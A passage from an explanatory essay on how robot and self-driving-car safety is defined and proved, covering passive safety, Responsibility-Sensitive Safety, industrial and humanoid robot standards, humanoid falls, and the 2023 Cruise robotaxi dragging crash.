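| **Passive orientation safety** | While moving, the robot touches nothing that it could see when it chose its path, and it never drives beyond the area it could see. | A known top speed. | Whoever comes from outside the robot's field of view, or runs into it at rest. |

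The guarantees are not listed strictly from weakest to strongest. Static safety is passive safety with the obstacles' top speed set to zero, and passive orientation safety requires less of the robot than passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues introduced passive orientation safety because a passively safe robot with an obstacle close behind it may have to stop, even when it could drive away. They argue that in places with lanes, it is reasonable to make the robot responsible only for what its sensors cover.

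The robot must be able to stop inside the area it could see when it chose its path. If it turns on a circle of radius r and has a field of view of γ radians, the visible stretch of its path is γr long. With a 90-degree view and a radius of half a metre, this is about 0.79 metres, so a robot that needs 1 metre to stop must not take that curve. Two robots driving side by side with narrow forward-facing sensors can still collide if their paths cross, because neither can see the other.

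### The distance condition

Under passive friendly safety, the robot may accelerate or choose a new path only if its distance d from every obstacle satisfies

d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + τV + V²/(2b₀) + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + ε(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed and b its braking power, so the robot covers v²/(2b) while braking. Braking takes v/b seconds, and in that time someone approaching at the top speed V covers Vv/b. That person then takes up to τ seconds to react, covering up to τV, and brakes at a rate of at least b₀, covering up to V²/(2b₀).

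The last term allows for the controller's delay. Up to ε seconds may pass between decisions, and the robot may spend that time accelerating at its maximum rate A. It then travels farther and, because it is going faster, takes longer to brake, which gives the other person more time to come closer. If the condition fails, the robot brakes along its current path, which passed an earlier check.

Passive safety uses the same condition without the two terms for the other person's reaction and braking. Setting V to zero as well gives static safety. Mitsch and colleagues measure d as the larger of the separations along two perpendicular axes. This is never more than the straight-line distance, so the simplification is conservative.

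### A robot and a cyclist

Suppose a robot moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². A cyclist approaches at 5 m/s, takes 1 second to react, and brakes at 2.5 m/s². The robot has no control delay, so the last term is zero.

The robot needs 2²/(2·2) = 1 metre and 1 second to stop, and the cyclist covers 5 metres in that second. Passive safety therefore requires 1 + 5 = 6 metres. The cyclist then covers another 5 metres while reacting and 5²/(2·2.5) = 5 metres while braking, so passive friendly safety requires 16 metres. The theorems assume some delay and a distance strictly greater than the sum. If the delay is 0.1 seconds and the robot can accelerate at 2 m/s², both distances grow by 1.42 metres.

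Maček and colleagues' original definition uses times instead of distances. Once the robot has stopped, its resting place must stay free of collisions for as long as the other party could need to brake, which is 2 seconds for this cyclist. If the cyclist is predicted to keep riding at full speed, the total is 1 + 5 + 10 metres, coincidentally also 16. This total counts the cyclist's braking distance twice and leaves out the reaction time. Including the reaction time in the braking time would raise it to 21 metres. Maček and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest refining it to account for the abilities of the particular object that might hit the robot.

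Now suppose the robot pulls into the cycle lane and begins to brake when the cyclist is 10 metres away. Passive safety allows this, because the gap is more than 6 metres. A second later the robot is at rest and the gap is 4 metres. Even if the cyclist began to react when the robot began to brake, they would need 10 metres to stop and have only 9, so they would hit the robot at a little over 2 m/s. If they notice the robot only once it has stopped, they hit it at the full 5 m/s. They might manage to swerve, but the distance condition is based only on braking.

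Mitsch and colleagues themselves object that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where others have no way to avoid it. If a cyclist then hits the robot, the robot has still behaved safely under the definition, because it was at rest.

If the robot starts braking 16 metres away, the cyclist can stop in time. A cyclist who reacts at once would need only 11 metres, and the extra 5 are for someone who notices the robot only after it has stopped. But passive friendly safety still depends on the designer's choice of τ and b₀. A cyclist who takes 2 seconds to react would need 21 metres. At 16 metres, if they notice the robot only when it stops, they reach it before they begin to brake. Mitsch and colleagues hold that an obstacle with enough room to stop is to blame if it "decides not to". That seems fair for a reckless cyclist, but this one made no such decision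 and only reacted more slowly than the designer had assumed, as many older people and children may.

### What the proofs establish

Mitsch and colleagues did their proofs in KeYmaera, a program for proving theorems about systems that combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous physical motion. The program did 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically, and the researchers supplied the crucial invariants, the conditions that stay true throughout the motion. The results hold for all values of the speeds, delays and braking powers, so an engineer can insert the figures for a particular robot. Passive friendly safety needs two kinds of proof. One shows that the robot behaves correctly in every possible run of the model. The other shows that the obstacle has at least one way to stop without a collision, though the obstacle might not use it.

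The group also extended passive safety to less ideal conditions. If the robot's estimate of its position may be wrong by 20 centimetres, the required distance grows by 20 centimetres. Poor braking increases the distance far more. In the cyclist example, if a slippery floor halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 2 metres and 2 seconds to stop, and passive safety requires 12 metres instead of 6.

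These guarantees depend on the model describing other people correctly. If the designer sets V to 5 m/s and a cyclist arrives at 8 m/s, the friendly distance should have been 29.8 metres instead of 16. Mitsch and colleagues accept that every model departs from reality to some extent, and propose a monitor that runs on the robot and compares its sensor measurements with what the model allows. When the measurements fall outside the model, the monitor triggers a fallback action such as stopping. For the fast cyclist, however, it may trigger too late, and the robot could stop across the cycle lane without leaving the cyclist enough room to brake.

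A robot that never moves would satisfy passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved several liveness results, which show that their robots can do something useful. On a straight path without obstacles, the robot can reach a waypoint and stop there if the target area is long enough for its approach speed. At 1 m/s, with braking of 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the area must be more than 55 centimetres long. They also proved that a robot can get across an intersection when a moving obstacle crosses its path, assuming the obstacle never falls below some minimum speed. Without that assumption, the obstacle could stop in the intersection and never leave. They proved further results with deadlines, including that every choice the controller permits gets the robot to the waypoint in time.

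These results only partly answer the objection, because nobody in them keeps moving into the robot's way, and the robot at the intersection follows passive safety, not passive friendly safety. The paper's figures for indoor driving also show how much caution slows a robot. With the nearest obstacle 1.25 metres away, a robot that accelerates and brakes at up to 1 m/s² and has a delay of 0.05 seconds can drive at 1.48 m/s if obstacles never move, but at only 0.77 m/s if they may move at 1 m/s. In a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance, the limits are 0.61 and 0.12 m/s. If the people nearby also brake at 1 m/s², each needs half a metre to stop, so passive friendly safety would not let the robot accelerate in that doorway at all.

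Even a robot that touches nobody can cause trouble by being in the way. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* that pedestrians detour around a robot, which can lead to congestion and safety concerns in a crowd. Their planner scores each possible path by how far it would divert individual people and how much it would disturb the general flow. None of the four guarantees includes a term for this disruption.

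### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The same questions apply to cars on public roads, which move faster. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) consider a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway. It cannot avoid a collision if one of them swerves into it. They write that forbidding a self-driving car to enter such situations would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

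The three researchers, all at the driving-technology company Mobileye, therefore gave up the aim of a car that is never in an accident. Under their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car must never cause an accident, and must be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The model is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It covers only the driving decisions of a car whose hardware and software are working properly.

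RSS formalizes five common-sense rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is limited. It must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the first of these rules, the minimum gap between a car travelling at speed v₁ and a car ahead of it travelling at v₂ is

v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v₂²/(2b_max),

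or zero if this is negative. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b_min. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. If both travel at 20 m/s and we take ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap is about 40 metres.

A gap smaller than this counts as dangerous. The proper response under RSS is for the rear car to keep to the acceleration limit during the response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car ahead, because each dangerous period ends without a collision.

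The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. At 10 m/s² the front car stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and a rear car that followed RSS but used all the freedom its rules allow would hit it. A higher b_max would cover more cases but lengthen the gap. If b_max were infinite, every car would have to treat the one ahead as stationary, and the gap would be 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what each driver may expect of the others.

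RSS makes much stronger assumptions about other drivers than passive safety does. With no delay, RSS requires 25 metres between the two cars. The passive safety condition allows for an obstacle that suddenly heads straight for the car at top speed V. With V at 20 m/s, the condition would require 150 metres, which is hardly practical on a motorway.

### Should safety depend on blame?

The best reason for defining safety by blame is that no car or robot controls what others do. A definition that counted every collision against a vehicle would fail every vehicle on the road, and would not help engineers tell a careful design from a careless one. Mitsch and colleagues also point out that if every moving thing were passively safe, there would be no collisions, since two objects at rest do not run into each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim the same for a road on which everyone follows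 RSS, and call it "utopia".

A proof of safety also avoids an impractical amount of test driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and think society will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Demonstrating this by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again after every change to the software. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, another theorem prover, to show that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

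However, the proof of utopia requires all traffic participants to obey the constraints, not just the self-driving car, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) makes clear. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules from the viewpoint of a single vehicle because it assumes no control over the others. On a real road, then, RSS shows at most that the self-driving car will not cause a crash.

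The main objection is that an agent can be blameless and still take part in injuries it could have prevented, as with the passively safe robot in the cycle lane. RSS partly meets this objection, because its last rule requires a car to avoid an accident even when someone else is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also consider requiring a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, but they leave this out because it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. Resolving the conflict would mean considering all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. The boundary of a car's responsibility therefore depends partly on what keeps the mathematics manageable, and the person in the car behind has no reason to accept that as a moral boundary.

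*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes a related criticism, that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car's departure from its proper response helps other road users. An example might be a driver who accelerates to make room for a lorry whose brakes have failed. The paper instead measures how much one agent's movement reduces the actions available to another. This measure would presumably assign responsibility to the robot in the cycle lane, because its stop leaves the cyclist almost no way to avoid a crash.

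Blame also depends on local custom. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats RSS as a set of obligations and permissions under which a car may drive assertively but not aggressively, and the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. Habli's question of who decides that a risk is acceptable therefore applies here too. When a regulator sets the reaction time and braking power that a robot may assume a cyclist has, it also decides that the guarantee won't cover cyclists who react more slowly or brake less hard.

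Later researchers have mostly revised the distances and assumptions in RSS. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) extends it to merging traffic, where other drivers' intentions are hard to predict. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024) mentions a risk-aware version that allows much smaller margins in some situations. The same paper notes that many developers use RSS only as an extra check on a plan. This check may reject a bad plan but does not help the car find a better one.

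Even with these changes, blame is not a measure of risk. Suppose two delivery robots both satisfy passive safety. One tends to stop just beyond blind corners, and cyclists run into it every week. The other waits where people can see it, and someone hits it once a year. Neither robot is ever to blame, so both are equally safe under a definition based on blame. Under Habli's definition and Guide 51, which consider how likely people are to get hurt and how badly, the first robot is far more dangerous.

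## Robots that must keep their balance

Passive safety only requires a robot to be at rest when a collision happens, but a robot arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps hurting them. Standards for industrial robots therefore limit the force on a person's body. These standards are written for robots that stay in place once they stop, such as an arm bolted to the floor, whereas a two-legged robot can fall over after it stops.

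### Limits on contact

ISO published a new edition of its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that Part 2 now contains the rules for robots that work beside people, which used to form a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. A factory that doesn't want a fence around its robot can use speed and separation monitoring, which keeps the robot and the person apart, or power and force limiting, which allows them to touch. (The rules also cover robots that a worker guides by hand.)

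Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot must stop before the person can reach it. If an arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop and someone walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 60 centimetres in that time. The arm must begin to stop while they are at least 60 centimetres outside its reach, plus an allowance for sensor errors. The distance condition for passive safety follows the same reasoning.

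Under power and force limiting, the designer has to keep every likely contact below limits that vary by body part. The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand. In transient contact, the robot pushes a body part that is free to move, such as an upper arm, so the contact is brief.

The standard limits both force and pressure, because the same force does more damage through a smaller area. A push of 100 newtons gives a pressure of 2 newtons per square centimetre through 50 square centimetres of padding, but 100 newtons per square centimetre through a metal edge of 1 square centimetre. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits matter most for sharp tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad or padded surfaces. The standard also requires a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to at most 250 millimetres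 per second. None of these limits refers to the robot's own condition.

### Why cutting the power can cause a fall

ISO 10218-2 also requires an emergency stop, which must end all hazardous functions of the machine. Cutting the power and locking the joints usually does this for an arm on a fixed base, because the arm then holds its pose and the base cannot tip.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that the specialised robot standards all rely on this assumption without stating it. The report presents the findings of a study group at the IEEE, an international association of engineers, which had over 60 members and met for more than a year (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). The group found one American standard for industrial mobile robots whose scope could include legged machines, but that standard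 covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. The standard for personal-care robots refers designers to stability tests for wheelchairs.

A two-legged robot needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO calls this actively controlled stability. Locking the robot's joints doesn't solve the problem, because a rigid body can still tip over. Prather and Keller write that engineers must generally assume a locked pose to be unstable.

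Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that pressing an ordinary emergency stop while a humanoid is walking cuts power to its motors at once, so the robot can no longer catch itself or lower itself under control. The resulting fall may be more dangerous than whatever made the person press the button. Nathan Bivans, who wrote the article, is chief technology officer of a company that sells robot safety controllers, so he has a commercial interest in more elaborate stops, but his physical reasoning is sound.

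Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, which lets us roughly estimate the hazard of a fall. If we treat the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of length L that pivots at its feet, its top hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 6.9 metres per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The fall releases about 530 joules, whereas the same robot moving at 250 millimetres per second carries about 2 joules. A real robot bends and slides, so these figures are only approximate, but they differ by a factor of about 250.

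Limiting a humanoid's walking speed does little to make its falls less dangerous. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which apply from 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). This limits how hard a walking robot bumps into someone, but nearly all the energy of a fall comes from the robot's height and weight.

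Cutting the power still has the advantage of working whatever has gone wrong with the software. A controlled descent depends on the sensors, computers and motors, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. If a robot is striking someone repeatedly, letting it drop may well be the lesser harm. The power-off state remains a useful last resort for these robots, but designers can't treat it as safe by definition.

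### Three meanings of stability

The IEEE group found that standards have no single definition of stability. Engineers use the word for a system that settles to an equilibrium, roughly as Lyapunov defined it. In everyday speech, a stable machine is one that can act in its surroundings without harming anything. For humanoids, stability means walking and balancing without falling, or at least managing the risk of a fall as people do.

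The everyday meaning is about other people and things, while the remaining two describe the robot. A manufacturer that has tested only whether its robot stays on its feet could therefore truthfully advertise it as "stable", and a customer could reasonably take that to mean it won't hurt anyone.

Prather and Keller's report also separates safety from performance. Safety means avoiding harm to people nearby, and the report treats it as a minimum that a robot either meets or fails. Performance covers how well the robot does its tasks and copes with changes, and performance tests may also measure the risk to the robot itself. This sense of safety is narrower than the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which also counts damage to the robot as harm. The narrower sense helps by making clear whom a safety test protects, but the report doesn't use it consistently, and at one point refers to guaranteeing a robot's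 "stability, and thus safety".

The proposed tests show how easily a robot's own stability can be confused with the safety of people around it. The group's six examples cover standing, walking, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall, and interacting with a person. The first five measure things like the strongest push the robot withstands, how often it falls, and how quickly it gets up. Only the last includes ratings of human comfort and safety. A robot could do very well on the first five by taking long, fast recovery steps, because none of them records whether someone could have been standing where its foot landed.

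Performance standards are also arriving sooner than safety standards. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes a new international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's standards require a humanoid to update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second, and to walk steadily at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground. E Lei, head of standards at the Beijing robot developer that led the drafting of the motion control part, told Beijing Daily that a humanoid can hardly move with fewer than 200 updates a second. These requirements help keep a robot upright, but they don't cover the position of anyone nearby.

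### Why failures per hour are a poor measure

Engineers usually rate a machine's safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. The most critical functions of industrial robots are usually rated at performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. This method works well for relays and brakes, which fail at a fairly predictable rate.

Balance is different because it depends on what happens to the robot. Suppose every component meets level d, and the controller recovers from 999 out of 1,000 hard pushes. The robot will fall about once in 83 years in a storeroom where it gets one hard push a month, but about every 100 days in a corridor where it gets ten a day. These falls happen without any part of the robot failing, and their hourly rate varies too much between the two places for a single figure to describe both.

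Prather and Keller therefore recommend rating such behaviour by how often it succeeds under stated conditions. They note that the car industry already analyses functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls that cause hazards even when there is no fault. They write that preventing the hazards of instability altogether "is not an option" for these robots, so designers can only reduce the risk and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. There is no standard test yet for the ability to keep or recover balance, so each manufacturer has to make its own case that its robot is safe enough.

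Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a walking humanoid may have to take more steps, recoil or throw its limbs about before it can come to rest. The IEEE group warns that these movements could create new hazards even when they keep the robot from falling.

### One push, step by step

Suppose an average-sized humanoid robot is standing at a workbench while a worker crouches half a metre in front of its ankles to pick up a screw. A loaded trolley rolls into the robot from behind and leaves its body moving forward at 1 metre per second.

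The controller first has to determine whether the robot can stay upright without moving its feet. One measure that the IEEE group suggests as a starting point for standards is the instantaneous capture point, the spot on the floor where the robot would have to put its weight in order to come to rest. In the simplest model, in which the robot's centre of mass stays at a constant height z, this is at

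x + v/ω, with ω = √(g/z),

where x is the position of the centre of mass and v its velocity. If z is 0.8 metres, ω is about 3.5 per second. With the centre of mass directly above the ankles, the capture point is then 1/3.5 metres, or about 29 centimetres, in front of them. The robot's toes reach only 12 centimetres forward, so pressing down with them will not stop the fall. It has to step.

The capture point also moves while the robot steps, and its distance from the point where the standing foot presses on the floor grows by a factor of e^(ωt). If the robot presses with its toes and the step takes 0.3 seconds, this distance grows from 17 to 47 centimetres, and the new foot has to reach 59 centimetres in front of the old ankle position. A step that takes 0.4 seconds has to reach 79 centimetres. Swinging the arms can shorten the step by turning the body back, but the hands then move fast through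 the space around the colleague's head.

The colleague is 50 centimetres away, so the robot can avoid falling only by stepping where they are crouching. A controller rewarded only for staying upright will try to do this. If the robot is still on its feet afterwards, its log will show a successful recovery, even though the robot was unstable in the everyday sense.

The robot could instead fall in a chosen direction. It can't fall backwards, because it is already moving forward, but it might twist and fall to one side. This protects the colleague and probably damages the robot. The robot also needs a clear strip of floor as long as it is tall, and sensors that can confirm nobody is there. Prather and Keller suggest that a manufacturer could prove this ability by pushing the robot in a test and checking which way it falls.

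The robot can also bend its knees and hips and sink to the floor. If it lowers its centre of mass from 80 to 40 centimetres under control before its legs give way, only about half of the 530 joules is left for the uncontrolled part of the fall. Its head and arms also reach less far. This protects people standing around the robot and, to some extent, the robot itself. It protects the crouching colleague less, because the robot is still moving forward and may slide into them. The IEEE group is also concerned that a slumping humanoid could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath.

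Neura Robotics, a German company, combines two of these choices in an 80-kilogram (176-pound) two-legged robot. The company's founder, David Reger, told Mint for *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* that when the robot detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it first tries to recover its balance, and collapses onto itself if it can't. He describes this as a way to minimise the risk to people nearby, which it probably is on an open floor. For the colleague in our example, though, the attempt to recover would be the dangerous part. The best order depends on where people are, so a balance controller without this information cannot choose it.

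A robot has better options before it is pushed than after. Prather and Keller sketch a version of speed and separation monitoring in which a humanoid stops stepping when someone comes near, keeps both feet on the ground, and takes a pose that would make it fall away from the person if it lost power. The protected region might have a radius equal to the robot's height and extend farther in the direction of travel. They offer this as an illustration, not as a rule for a standard.

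Such a region is large. If a robot walking at 1 metre per second slows steadily to a stop in one second, it covers half a metre, while a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres. Adding the robot's height of 1.63 metres, in case it falls towards the person, gives about 3.6 metres, which is wider than many corridors. A fixed arm with the same stopping time would not need the allowance for falling.

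Force limits are even harder to transfer. The existing limits come from work on single robot arms and relate to the onset of pain, and the IEEE group considers it completely unknown how they would apply to a humanoid. They also concern people deliberately working with a robot, not bystanders it happens to hit. Engineers who applied these limits to a robot that roams a building would skip the risk assessment on which the limits depend.

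### Experiments on falling

Researchers have made good progress on predicting and softening falls, though mostly to protect the robot. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review of 121 studies, describes a method that predicts a fall more than one second ahead from patterns in the robot's state data. That is a long warning, because an imbalance grows about 33-fold in a second in the model used above. Another group in the review built a library of "self-protective" falls, from which the robot picks the one that suits its current state.

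*SafeFall* (2025) describes a system that limits fall damage to a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot. A small neural network monitors the robot's state and does nothing until it classifies a fall as unavoidable. A second controller then takes over and steers the robot into the fall that should do the least damage. The researchers trained this controller by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, and based the reward on damage to the hardware. They tested it on the real robot in falls forward off a step, backwards and sideways, and in falls they caused with a rope while the robot ran at 3 metres per second. The protected robot did significantly better than one that fell without protection. The researchers call this failing safely, and they expect it to let laboratories try more aggressive experiments, among other benefits.

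Padding can also protect the robot. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that a humanoid called PM01 fell after slips, power cuts and collisions with obstacles. Without padding, one or two hard falls were enough to crack its housing, damage circuit boards and jam or break its actuators, but with padding it kept working. The researchers call this a test of "passive safety", meaning that the robot survives, which is not what the term means in research on robot navigation. Padding might also soften a blow to a person, but testing that would require measuring force and pressure on something like a human body, as in the industrial standards.

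Some robots may be able to avoid falling by leaning on something. Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022), in *First do not fall*, trained a neural network to choose where a damaged humanoid should put its hand on a nearby wall. In simulation, a robot 1.75 metres tall and weighing 100 kilograms avoided more than 75 per cent of avoidable falls. The network's inputs are the wall's angle and distance and the robot's posture, so it could not take into account someone standing against the wall.

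Some work prioritises the safety of bystanders. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) cites a small humanoid, NAO, that changes the path of its fall to avoid injuring people in front of it. Yet the same paper, which plans for a robot seated opposite a child, treats minimising hardware damage as a priority in a fall because such robots are expensive. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains one controller to prevent falls, soften them and get up again. The paper also surveys methods that steer a falling body towards safer points of contact. Engineers could adapt these methods to steer the robot away from people if the controller knew where the people were.

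A fall predictor could help people more directly by sounding an alarm. With one second's warning, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could move a distance almost equal to the robot's height, although they would spend part of that second reacting. Bivans proposes that robots send stability warnings to devices worn by workers, but the lead time he describes is milliseconds, which is long enough for another machine to react but far too short for a person.

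### Injuries at public shows

Makers of humanoid robots told Mint in 2026 that they knew of no case in which a humanoid robot had seriously injured or killed anyone. Humanoids have caused less serious injuries, mostly at public shows, and one of these may have involved the robot's balance control.

In footage from China that circulated in early 2026, a Unitree G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, and a man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* reports that the robot thrashed its limbs on the ground and hit him in the face. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, claimed that Unitree had trained the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. If he is right, the robot injured the man by trying to regain its own stability. His explanation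 is plausible, and Futurism mentions other videos of fallen G1 robots thrashing, but it is a competitor's interpretation of a video, not the finding of an investigation.

The man was hurt because he went towards the robot, which people seem to do readily. *China’s Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* (Ngo, 2026) describes how Iron, a humanoid made by the car company Xpeng, lost its balance at a shopping mall in Shenzhen on 31 January 2026, and staff rushed forward before it hit the ground. Estimates of who a falling robot could hit should therefore include people who try to stop the fall. Training staff to stand back would probably protect them more cheaply than a better controller, though some robots would break.

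In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* calls it a perfect roundhouse kick, and the boy was not seriously hurt. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, the robot was performing martial-arts moves near children without clear barriers, and the exact cause of the kick was not established. In the video, the robot hits the boy without losing its balance, even though swinging one leg at full speed while standing on the other is a demanding test of stability.

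A robot can also injure someone without falling or striking out. In February 2026 an elderly spectator in China went to hospital after colliding with a robot. Witnesses quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator had been trying to get out of its way.

### A standard for robots that can fall over

ISO is now writing a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. According to the proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, companies were already using such robots in industry, but no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in preparation. ISO approved the project in May 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, and by February 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. The industry could not agree on a definition of "humanoid", so the experts decided not to define it and grouped together all robots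 that may fall over when they lose power. The standard will therefore also cover four-legged robots and wheeled balancing robots.

By June 2026 the project had reached committee-draft consultation, in which ISO's own technical committee studies a draft. Once the committee agrees, ISO issues a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote, and then holds a confirmation vote on the final text (ISO, 2026). Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the group was aiming for publication around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers have to borrow from standards written for machines that cannot tip over, and Prather and Keller warn against picking and choosing rules from those standards.

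ISO 25785-1 leaves out much of what this section has described. It covers only robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not apply to a shopping mall, a school sports day or a show at a tourist attraction. It also excludes robots that people ride, such as self-balancing vehicles. A second part will cover how companies install and use the robots, presumably including how much space they leave around a robot in case it falls.

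## Self-driving cars that stop when something goes wrong

Makers of self-driving cars have kept the traditional safe state, a standstill, because a car, unlike a humanoid, doesn't fall over when it loses power. But other people use the road, and they can get hurt because of where the car stops or how it gets there.

### The minimal risk condition

The industry takes its vocabulary from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering association SAE International. J3016 defines the minimal risk condition as the stable, stopped condition that an automated vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available. The vehicle only has to be "stable stopped", so a car blocking the doors of a fire station would satisfy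 the definition. J3016 also disclaims any safety scope.

When a self-driving car's monitoring software detects a fault, a collision or a situation the car cannot handle, the software selects a manoeuvre, and the car carries it out until it has stopped. In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, described how its cars chose a manoeuvre after a fault. Cruise sorted faults into five "degraded states".

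| Degraded state | Condition of the car | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A harmless fault that needs maintenance | Keeps working until the end of its shift |
| **2** | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| **3** | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| **4** | Partial loss of its main driving system | Slows gradually while steering clear of places such as intersections |
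| **5** | Total loss of its main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

The scheme grades a car by how well it can still drive. That ability matters, because a car that can't steer reliably shouldn't cross a cycle lane to reach the kerb. But the scheme would give a fault the same grade on an empty street as outside a school.

The software handled collisions separately. It estimated how likely an injury was, partly from the type of object and which side of the car it hit. It distinguished only between large objects, such as vehicles, and small ones, and it treated every small object as a possible person. After a severe rating, the car made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a milder rating, it made an "outermost lane stop", driving to the edge of the road to get out of traffic.

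### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street in San Francisco, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars drove off. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the robotaxi's lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived.

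The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of the robotaxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi began to brake only in the last quarter of a second, hit her at 18.6 mph, and ran over her with its left front wheel. The Nissan's driver fled.

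The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About 0.05 seconds later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. The software inferred which side of the car had been hit from where it had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, the car's lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision, and selected an outermost lane stop instead of an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not treat the car's position as a place to stop.

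A check on the car's own motion ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back, and 3.8 seconds after the impact its traction control, which limits wheel spin, came on. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from the other wheels' that the software put the car into a degraded state. Exponent writes that this triggered an immediate stop. Koopman describes a gradual one, which fits the timing better because the car took another three seconds to stop. He notes that without this check, the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

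After the impact, the software never recognised that a person was under the car. It stopped because the car was no longer driving properly. It might not have stopped for someone trapped where they did not hold back a wheel.

By its own measures, the robotaxi was not in a degraded state just before the crash. Technicians had recalibrated one of its cameras that morning, and Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman concludes that engineers must look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults.

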